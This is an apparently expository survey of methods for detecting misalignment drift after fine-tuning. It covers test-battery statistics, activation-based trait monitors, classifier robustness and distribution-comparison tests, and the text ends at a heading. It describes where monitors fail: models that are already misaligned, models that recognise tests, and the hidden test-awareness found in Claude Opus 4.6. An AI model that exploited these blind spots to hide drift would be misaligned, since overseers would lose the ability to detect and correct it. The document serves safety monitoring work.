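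Most of the noise came from the models, and the classifier contributed only 2 to 16% of it. When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. An operator who wants more precision should so add questions before switching to a better classifier.

On the self-interest and oversight questions, the minimum detectable drift was roughly 3 to 11 points. It was lowest for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and highest for Llama, which did so about 63% of the time. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes", so it is about 0.05 at 95% and 0.23 at 63%. Detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. The harmful-request battery, which had 35 questions and no paraphrases, had a minimum detectable drift of 11 to 23 points.

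The main results compare each model with a matched control, which is the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of aligned self-interest answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
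| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, but its score moved by 30 points with reasoning off. The gap was just as clear on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of training, where the model gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Readings of its internal activations had also shifted.

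An operator who reported only an overall score could have missed the effect of even the largest dose of harmful training data. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, with reasoning on, training on 100% harmful answers lowered the overall aligned rate by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The aligned rate on self-interest questions fell by about 18 points. Picking the worst of seven results tends to exaggerate the drop, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiment, and the rate on those fell by 12 points.

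### Why reasoning might hide drift

A little reasoning hid most of the drift in the 75% model. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text). Self-interest drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 with 256 tokens, a limit that often cut the reasoning off mid-thought. In the 100% model, 256 tokens reduced the drift from 39.8 points to 20.4, and longer reasoning never brought it below about 15.

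Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. If so, any text in the reasoning phase might move the model back toward its old behavior. When Kaplan filled that phase with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence, drift in the 75% model fell from 22.9 points to about 15. This is weak evidence, because the filler had a statistically clear effect in only one of four comparisons.

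Another explanation is that reasoning through a question can bring back behavior the model learned in its original safety training. This fits the finding that the model's own reasoning lowered the measured drift much more than filler did. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the measured drift was only 4.7 points.

The third is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raised even the control's aligned rate from 84% to 97%, and differences between models shrink when all of them are near 100%. But this can't explain most of a 30-point drift.

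Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned its way to a selfish plan and then gave an innocent answer. Only 6 of 349 self-interest replies from the 75% model did this. The check was rough because Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning. A better test of the first explanation would be to fine-tune on the same answers with reasoning included and see whether the drift appears.

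Reasoning sometimes makes a model look less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that an unmodified Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers to 30.2% of HarmBench requests with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), a measure of alignment failure in Qwen3-8B rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. A reasoning model needs testing with reasoning both on and off, because nobody can say in advance which setting will show the problem.

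Scores also depend on how the operator treats unfinished answers. In Kaplan's main experiments, when Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. The control ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts. The longest deliberations seemed to show somewhat more drift, so discarding them probably made the models' drift look smaller than it was.

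### Do grades beat yes-or-no labels?

In theory they should, because a label throws information away. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on the analysis of sex and gender in health research, notes that splitting a bell-curve measure at its median can cost as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. A cut further out costs more. For a small shift in a bell curve, the share of the information that a label keeps is

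φ(c)² / [Φ(c) × (1 − Φ(c))]

where c is the distance from the mean to the cut in standard deviations, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(c) is the area below it. A cut at the median keeps 64%. A cut two standard deviations out keeps only 13%, so a monitor that uses labels would need nearly eight times as many answers.

Kaplan's results were much less favorable to grading. The judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated stored replies from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, its ratings showed a drift of −0.02 points for the 75% model. The scores left almost no room to measure a change, because 97% of the control's replies already received the maximum of 7.

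The published interval implies that the judge's minimum detectable drift in that comparison was about 0.15 points. The 100% model drifted by 0.60 points on the judge's scale and by 12.1 percentage points on the classifier's. Each drift is about four times the minimum detectable on its scale, so the two scorers were about equally sensitive. The judge reached this sensitivity with one set of answers, while the classifier used two, which is a modest advantage for grading.

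Grading helped more when the scores had room to change. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's aligned rate fell by 2.2 points, well within the noise, but its average rating fell by 0.42, which the judge could detect. Grades should be useful when many answers get slightly worse and the reference answers are spread over several grades. If a few answers become blatantly bad and the rest stay the same, labels should do about as well.

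When a model already gets the top rating, ratings mainly miss declines too small to lower the score by a point. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, rated answers from an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and from the same model run with inference optimizations. The ordinary model scored 7 on all 40 arithmetic problems, and Kaplan concludes from this that ratings can't measure arithmetic at all. That seems too strong, because when one optimization made the model get 8 of the 40 wrong, its average rating fell by 1.24 points. Still, when a question has a definite answer, checking the final number is simpler than asking a judge to rate the response.

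When nearly every answer earns the top grade, a finer scale won't help much, because the judge can detect little difference between the answers. Harder questions, on which the reference model sometimes makes mistakes, can help, but they also add noise because scores vary more in the middle of the scale.

Switching off reasoning worked like a harder test for the 75% model. It raised the minimum detectable drift from 3.2 points to about 13 (estimated from the published interval), but raised the measured drift from 1.2 points to 30.4. Harder questions are worth using when they increase the measured drift more than the noise, though Wang argues that they can't yet make up for a small test battery.

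### Why rare behavior takes thousands of replies

Published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%, which makes changes hard to measure. Suppose misaligned answers rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of independent replies needed from each model is

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

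With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.009, the bracket is 0.0129 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 4,050. Even with that many answers from each model, the operator would expect only 16 misaligned answers from the old model and 36 from the new one.

Replies to the same question are not independent, so a comparison needs more of them. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, which made a comparison's variance as much as three times larger in Kaplan's experiment. With three times the variance, a comparison that needed 4,050 replies would need about 12,000. Many studies of emergent misalignment rely on the eight questions that Betley's team selected. Kaplan argues that such a study has only eight independent observations, however many replies it collects.

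That is right if the aim is to describe how the model behaves in general. If an operator only wants to know whether the model has changed, thousands of replies to eight fixed questions can be enough, though they can't show how far the change extends beyond those questions.

### What sets off a false alarm

Sampling noise is the most common cause of false alarms, and a null test on the reference model measures it. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of batteries, as it does with the number of days. Running three batteries with reasoning on and off gives six tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. A simple remedy is to repeat a positive test with fresh answers before acting on it.

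**Correlated questions.** If the operator treats 180 paraphrases as 180 separate questions, the error bar will usually be too narrow and chance differences will look real. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. To avoid this problem, Kaplan resampled whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, and measured how much the result varied.

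The unmodified Qwen's scores differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. One gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that misunderstood the question, so how the classifier handles confused answers may explain part of the gap. Hardware can also change the text directly. In the optimization study, Kaplan ran one model on two machines with randomness switched off, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order. Both models in a comparison should therefore run on the same server.

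Software can cause a similar problem. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, should in theory leave the larger model's behavior unchanged. When Kaplan used it with Llama, the average rating fell by 0.14 points, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. Kaplan did not establish the cause. Before the study, Kaplan had set 0.3 points as the smallest difference of practical interest. An operator who also sets a threshold in advance can ignore shifts below it, even when they are statistically significant, as this one was.

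Claude Opus 5 rated the same answers 0.36 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5 did, though both ranked them similarly. Switching from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 between the old model's test and the new one's would produce an apparent decline larger than that 0.3-point limit. Rescoring stored replies with the new judge avoids this, as it does when a filter changes.

Fine-tuning can lower a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data is harmless. Training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Someone who trained on suspect data and compared the result only with the unmodified model would blame the data for the whole drop. Training a second copy on clean data, with the same settings and number of examples, separates the effect of the suspect data from the effect of fine-tuning. Operators still need the comparison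 with the unmodified model, because users will notice the total change whatever caused it.

A result that shows no drift needs an error bar as much as one that does. With reasoning on, the 90% interval for the 75% model ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so Kaplan could rule out a self-interest drift of more than about 3 points in that setting. With reasoning off, the interval for the 25% model ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so that model showed no clear drift but could have drifted by 9 points.

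### Screening ordinary prompts

Fixed questions can reveal only the kinds of behavior they cover, and a model may recognize them as a test. Two judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but Kaplan didn't study a model that hides drift on purpose. Running the old and new models on a large sample of real requests would partly avoid both problems. Having a judge read every answer would be expensive at that scale, so it makes sense to let a cheap classifier choose which ones the judge reads.

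*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a two-stage screen of this kind, though on benchmark prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to decide when a question about demographic groups calls for treating the groups differently, and to explain its decision. Fine-tuning improved the decisions but made some of the explanations more harmful. The researchers ran 1,624 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and flagged a prompt if the fine-tuned model's explanation scored more than 0.01 higher for toxicity. A judge that was given the correct decision then compared the two explanations and confirmed or rejected the flag. It confirmed the flag for 435 of the 1,624 prompts (26.8%).

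On 400 pairs that people had labeled, the screen caught 81% of the real cases at the 0.01 limit, and 72% of its flags were correct. At 0.005, it caught 91% of the cases, but only 58% of its flags were correct. At 0.05, it caught 37% of the cases, and 91% of its flags were correct. In a separate check on 200 pairs, the judge found 80% of the cases that people found. If the two stages miss cases independently, together they would catch about 65% of the real cases.

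One of the paper's numbers casts doubt on these results. Pan and colleagues report that 95% of the fine-tuned model's explanations had toxicity scores below about 0.00013. If 26.8% of the scores had risen by more than 0.01, at least 26.8% would be above 0.01, so the two percentages can't both describe the same scores. The two-stage design is still reasonable, but operators should choose the limit from their own data instead of copying 0.01.

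The screen also lacks a null test. It counts explanations that became worse and ignores those that became better, so random variation alone would produce some cases. Running the old model twice on the same prompts and screening one set of explanations against the other would show how many cases to expect by chance. Only the excess over that number is evidence of drift.

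## Readings from a model's internal activations

Scoring a model's answers can miss drift, for example when reasoning hides it. An operator who has the model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, around 4,000 of them in a small open model. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the point, and a monitor can measure how far it moves in directions that correspond to particular traits.

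### How to make a trait direction

Take the original model and choose a trait, such as harmlessness. Write several system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that tell the model to show the trait, and several that tell it to do the opposite. Ask the same questions under all of them, and record the activations at one layer, at the last token before the answer begins. Then average each group, subtract one average from the other, and divide by the length of the result:

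d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

Here h₊ is the average under prompts that show the trait, h₋ is the average under prompts that oppose it, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The trait direction d therefore has length 1, and it stays fixed from then on.

To measure a later version of the model, run both versions on the same neutral prompts and average the activations of each. If the original's average is h₀ and the later version's is h₁, then

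change in the trait reading = (h₁ − h₀) · d

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Dividing the change by ‖h₀‖ makes it comparable between models, whose activations differ greatly in size.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, suppose h₊ = (4, 3) and h₋ = (1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the trait direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the original model's average on neutral prompts is (8, 6), which has length 10, and one fine-tune moves it to (8.3, 6.4). The reading changes by 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, or 5% of the original length. Another fine-tune moves the average the same distance from the original, to (8.4, 5.7), but the reading changes by 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0 because the movement is at right angles to the trait direction.

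These readings are cheap, since the model doesn't have to write any answers and no judge has to grade them.

### From persona vectors to a seven-trait monitor

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the forerunner of this method, the persona vector, in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is also the difference between two averages, but the averaged activations come from the model's responses, such as evil and helpful ones, rather than from the end of the prompt.

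Nghiem and colleagues combined seven trait directions into one monitor. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five prompts for it and five against it, and paired every prompt with 30 questions, so the average for each set covers 150 activations. They then tracked drift with 115 neutral prompts, on subjects from neural networks to loneliness.

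To learn how the seven readings relate to dangerous behavior, the researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, GSM8K, and a mostly harmless mixture with some answers to harmful requests. Every 10 steps, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and measured its rate of misaligned answers on 72 questions. For each of the four models, they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts this rate from the seven readings. The researchers call a checkpoint dangerous if its measured rate exceeds 6%, and the monitor flags it if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

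They tested the monitors on three datasets they had kept out of this calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitors missed 4 of those (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

The monitors' accuracy depended on the choice of directions. Monitors built the same way on seven unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints, and those built on random directions missed 44%. A persona vector for evil, which the researchers rebuilt using the original method, missed only 3.7% but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe checkpoints. Its results are not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers measured it on a different and smaller set of prompts, 20 instead of 115.

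The 2.0% false-positive rate probably makes the monitor look more accurate than it is. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from training on the number sequences, which never made any model dangerous and changed the activations only slightly, so they were easy to classify as safe. All five false positives were among the other 95, a rate of 5.3%. These errors were mild, though, because each came from a run that later became dangerous.

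A harder test used stories about extreme sports. The researchers trained one copy of each model on stories that endorsed recklessness and another on cautious stories written for the same prompts. The monitors missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. This is better evidence that the readings can separate harmful from harmless training, because the two copies differed only in the content of their training stories. The monitor did worse on Qwen, missing 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints.

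The monitor gives little advance warning. Only four of the 24 dangerous runs in the main test triggered the alarm before the checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6%. Sixteen triggered it at that checkpoint, and the other four triggered it later. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The exact moment of crossing is also uncertain, because with 72 answers the 6% line falls between four misaligned answers and five. The monitor is mainly useful for deciding when to run a more resource-intensive check.

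### Why distance alone is not enough

A simpler monitor would measure only how far the activations had moved. Most of the drift in the calibration runs was along a single line, which accounted for 79% of the variation between runs and led toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Distance along this line therefore looks like a natural measure of danger.

Two Llama runs moved about equally far along the line, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtly wrong advice did so 29.2% of the time. The runs had different profiles across the seven traits, which a single distance can't capture. Monitors that used only the distance along the line missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints in the main test, and those that used the total distance in any direction missed 24.0%.

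Distance is a poor guide because harmless training moves the activations too. Training on the cautious sports stories moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, yet the model gave no misaligned answers at the end of training. Long training makes this worse. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout, but a monitor that used only distance along the line flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

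The readings may not measure exactly the traits they are named after. With only the honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility readings, the monitor made the same decisions as with all seven, and with honesty alone it missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The most informative traits also varied from model to model. A higher power-seeking reading may therefore reflect some other change from fine-tuning, and the monitor works by learning which combinations of readings go with bad answers.

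### When the monitor needs recalibrating

What the monitor learns holds only for conditions close to those of its calibration. Nghiem and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time:

| What changed | Dangerous checkpoints missed before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main test) | 1.8% | not needed |
| Another model reworded the trait prompts | 8.8% | 4.6%, with a new threshold |
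| Training changed all the weights, not just a LoRA add-on | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a new threshold |
| A larger model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0% | 0% |
| A larger model, Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 100% | 16.4%, with a monitor fitted to that model |
| Training started from an already misaligned model | 100% | no reliable setting |

When training changed all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well but predicted rates that were too low, so lowering the threshold helped. The researchers chose the lower threshold after seeing the test results, which makes 8.9% a best case.

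The last row is the most worrying for gradual drift. The monitor measures movement from a starting point, so a model that is already misaligned at the start may not move much further. Recalibration didn't solve this, because with thresholds of up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous. An operator who resets the reference after each update could have the same problem, so it is safer to keep measuring from an early version that has passed thorough behavioral tests.

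Longer training is easier to account for. The researchers fitted another monitor that adjusts for the number of training steps, and calibrated it partly on a long harmless run. It flagged every dangerous checkpoint in the 626-step runs on risky financial advice. On the Alpaca runs, it wrongly flagged no checkpoints for three of the models and 2.8% for the fourth.

Calibration also needs examples of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers left out all the harmful advice and the extreme sports data, the remaining data contained three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. The monitors for those three models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. Mistral still had 65 dangerous examples, from insecure code and harmful requests, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. Putting the sports data back reduced the overall miss rate to 7.6%, even though calibration still included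 no harmful advice. The examples don't have to match the topic of the future drift, but an operator has to misalign some copies of the model on purpose and test them. This takes substantial effort, though the operator can use the same monitor for many similar training runs.

### Harmless training can move a reading further than harmful data

Kaplan used the code from Nghiem and colleagues to take readings from the models trained on mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice. The power-seeking reading of Qwen3.5-9B rose steadily with the harmful share. Relative to the copy trained only on correct advice, the reading had covered 20% of its full shift at 25% harmful, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. The model's answers with reasoning off had also covered 71% of their full drift at 75% harmful. The reading picked up a change that was barely visible in the answers with reasoning on.

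But training on correct advice had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did. The harmful content added 43 thousandths of the activations' original length, which implies roughly 86 for the correct advice. An alarm set for any movement of more than 50 thousandths from the unmodified model would therefore go off for the model trained on correct advice, although its answers to the self-interest questions were no worse than before. Kaplan concludes that the readings are sensitive but not specific.

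This doesn't contradict the extreme-sports result, because the monitor in that experiment was trained to combine all seven readings, while Kaplan looked at the raw readings one at a time. Kaplan also used more training examples than Nghiem and colleagues (6,000 versus 1,000) and applied LoRA adapters to more parts of the model. Kaplan didn't fit a seven-trait monitor to these models, so it is unclear whether one would have flagged the copy trained on correct advice. Until someone tests that, raw readings need the same clean-data control as answer scores.

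Even with that control, chance differences between training runs add a lot of noise. Kaplan trained two copies on the same fully harmful data with different random seeds. The two copies' readings differed by 22% of the full shift for confidence, 16% for power-seeking and 2% for harmlessness. Using different test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%, so an error bar based on the prompts alone is much too narrow.

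For power-seeking, the two copies differed by 6.8 thousandths. If that is a typical standard error for the difference between two training runs, the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × 6.8, or about 19 thousandths, which is 44% of the full shift. The model trained on 25% harmful advice, at 8.8 thousandths, would be well below this minimum, and the one trained on 50%, at 21.3, would be just above it. The minimum could easily be off by a factor of two, because the standard error is estimated from only one pair of runs. Training several copies on each dataset and averaging their readings would give a better estimate and reduce the noise.

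Seed noise matters only when an operator wants to know whether the data caused a change. To find out whether a new version differs from the old one, the operator can compare the two directly, because the readings are very repeatable. Kaplan measured the same fully harmful model in three runs on different machines, and every trait reading agreed to within 0.3 thousandths.

### Classifiers trained on an earlier version

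The monitor applies a trait direction from one version of a model to later versions. Some safety filters are reused across versions in the same way. These filters are small classifiers that take as input a model's embedding of a text, which is a list of numbers such as the activation at the last token. If the company updates the model but keeps the old classifier, the embeddings may change in ways that make the classifier's outputs useless.

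In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this failure. They trained a classifier to separate toxic from harmless comments on news sites, using embeddings from small Qwen models. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 85%. They then added random noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. A perturbation of about 0.02 reduced the ROC-AUC to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

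The classifier's confidence gave little sign of this. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had confidence above 80%. This happens because a classifier of this kind adds up weighted coordinates to get a logit, and its confidence depends only on how far the logit is from zero. If noise moves a toxic comment's logit from +2 to −2, the verdict flips from toxic to harmless but the confidence is still 88%. An operator who watched only average confidence might dismiss the small drop.

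The paper simulates drift by adding noise to embeddings, without updating a real model, and the simulated drift was probably much larger than the paper suggests. The paper equates a perturbation of 0.02 with turning the embedding by about 1 degree. But adding noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates gives a perturbation with a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

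A turn of 1 degree fits a different version of the experiment, in which every embedding moves by 0.02 in the same direction. This adds nearly the same amount to every logit, so it should barely change the ranking of comments, and therefore the ROC-AUC. But the paper reports that large shifts of this kind also lowered the ROC-AUC to about chance, which is hard to explain. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail while its confidence stays high, but not how often real updates cause this.

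A shared shift could still do harm, because filters use a fixed threshold. If an update lowers every logit by 2, a toxic comment's score could fall from 0.73 to 0.27, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. The ROC-AUC would not change. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update. Whether or not the operator retrains it, it makes sense to run a stored set of labeled examples through the new version and check both the ranking and the share of harmful examples that the filter blocks.

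### Translating activations into text

Trait directions measure only traits that someone chose in advance. A newer approach translates activations into ordinary text, which may reveal things nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

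Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The audit found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test. The output didn't mention this, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed it.

Anthropic's interpretability team expects that problem to grow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. By December 2026 the team had shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, including ways to monitor for misalignment that a model never puts into words.

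## Tests that compare whole distributions

An average rating, a refusal rate and a trait reading each reduce a model's behavior to one number, and behavior can change while that number stays the same. Suppose every answer from an old model has a risk score of 0.10, while nine out of ten answers from the new model score 0.06 and the tenth scores 0.46. The average is still 0.10 and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks nothing, but one answer in ten now scores just under the threshold.

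Checking the standard deviation as well would reveal this change, but not every change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bell curve and a Poisson distribution that both have a mean and standard deviation of 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, about 16% of the bell curve is unsafe (the paper says 18%) and none of the Poisson distribution is. Telling these two apart requires comparing the whole distributions.

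### Three ways to measure the difference

The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. A cumulative curve F(x) gives the share of outputs that score x or less, so

KS = the largest value of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)| over all scores x

Suppose five old outputs score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30, and five new ones score 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. At a score of 0.12, the old cumulative curve is at 0.8 and the new one is at 0.2. This is the largest gap between the curves, so the KS statistic is 0.6.

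The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs a single number for each output, such as a risk score, a judge's rating or a length. *You've Changed* (2025) applies it to psycholinguistic features of text to detect when someone has modified a model that outsiders can only query. KS responds to changes in the mean, spread and shape of a distribution, but not to how far the outputs move. If 5% of outputs move from 0.30 to 0.49 and no others score in between, the KS statistic is 0.05, the same as if they had moved to 0.31. If a filter's scores are all 0 or 1, the statistic is the difference in block rates.

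The Wasserstein distance does measure how far scores move. It is the smallest average distance the old scores would have to move to become the new ones. For two samples of the same size, it equals the average gap between matching scores after each sample is sorted. In the five-score example, the gaps are 0.03, 0.10, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.126. That equals the rise in the average, because every sorted score went up. In the opening example, where the average didn't change, the Wasserstein distance is 0.072.

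MMD works on vectors, such as embeddings of whole answers. It requires a kernel, a function that rates how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

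If outputs in each sample have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other but 0.7 to outputs in the other sample, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. If the two samples come from the same distribution, MMD² is about zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. With a realistic sample size, the choice of kernel determines which differences it detects. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which tests whether a company's API is serving the model the company claims, gets good results from a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two pieces of text differ. This test detects fine-tuning, watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely). A kernel on embeddings would be better at detecting changes in meaning, but it would also detect harmless changes of topic.

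An operator needs to know how large each distance gets by chance. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the two samples, then shuffling them into two random groups and recalculating the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level.

### Why a small harmful share stays hidden

Suppose a share m of a model's outputs starts to come from a harmful distribution with cumulative curve G, and the rest stay as they were. The new curve is a mixture:

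F_new = (1 − m) × F_old + m × G

Subtracting the old curve gives

F_new − F_old = m × (G − F_old)

If a share m of outputs becomes harmful, the true gap between the two cumulative curves widens by at most m, because two cumulative curves can never be more than 1 apart. For example, if 4% of outputs become harmful, the true gap is at most 0.04, however bad those outputs are.

For two samples of sizes n₁ and n₂, a KS test at the 5% level needs a gap of about

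1.36 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 outputs in each sample, the limit is 0.19. Two such samples typically differ by about 0.12 even when nothing has changed, so the test normally misses a 4% share of harmful outputs. Lowering the limit to 0.04 takes about 2,300 outputs in each sample. A 4% share produces a gap of 0.04 only if all the harmful outputs score higher than the old ones. If some of them score low, the gap is smaller and the test needs more data.

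Wasserstein distance and MMD have the same problem, because both shrink in proportion to m. MMD² shrinks with m², so when m is 4%, MMD² is only 0.16% of what it would be after a complete switch to harmful outputs.

A larger reference lowers the KS limit somewhat. With 500 reference scores and a window of 100 recent ones, the limit falls from 0.19 to 0.15. It can't fall below 0.136 however large the reference grows, because the window still has only 100 scores.

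These limits apply to a single test. A monitor that recalculates KS after every output has many more chances of a false alarm, so it needs a higher limit. Leong set the limit using simulated streams of harmless prompts and got 0.292 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.187 with a reference of 500. When 30% of the prompts in a stream became harmful, a change that can widen the gap by at most 0.30, the monitor detected it in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference and in all 10 with the larger one.

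### Betting that the model has changed

An operator could keep collecting data and test again after each batch, instead of looking only at the latest 100 outputs. With an ordinary test, each repeat increases the false-alarm rate. A betting test avoids this. It keeps a running "wealth" that grows when the data contradict the no-change hypothesis, and it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a fixed level.

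Richter and colleagues use one to compare a baseline model with a current version, through these steps:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Send the same prompt to both models and score each answer from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
3. Put both scores through a small neural network φ, whose output always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has trained only on earlier prompts.
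4. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the amount of change the operator will tolerate.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, this is 20.
6. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and go on to the next prompt.

The network learns to give high values to scores typical of the baseline and low values to scores typical of the current model. If φ(b) = 0.03, φ(b′) = −0.02, and the tolerance is zero, the wealth grows by 5%.

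If the two models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair and leaves the wealth unchanged on average. Wealth from fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs or how often the operator checks it. The network must place its bet before it sees the new scores, because otherwise it could fit the bet to noise.

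When the model has changed, the wealth grows exponentially. If it grows by 5% per prompt, it reaches 1.05⁶¹ = 19.6 after 61 prompts and 1.05⁶² = 20.6 after 62, so the alarm comes at prompt 62. The actual wealth fluctuates because individual answers vary.

Dividing by exp(ε) makes the test ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is no more than ε, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε) on average. This factor is never above 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

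A larger ε delays the alarm. With ε = 0.03, the wealth grows by about 1.9% per prompt instead of 5% (1.05/exp(0.03) ≈ 1.019), and the alarm comes after 160 prompts instead of 62. With ε = 0.05, the wealth shrinks slightly and the alarm probably never comes.

A tolerance also makes the test a poor choice for monitoring one long stream, because the wealth decays while nothing changes. After 100 uneventful prompts with ε = 0.03, it could be down to 0.05, and the same drift would then take about 320 prompts to trigger the alarm. An operator can start a new test for each scheduled check, but each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM charts avoid this decay by never letting the running total fall below zero.

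### What the auditing test detected

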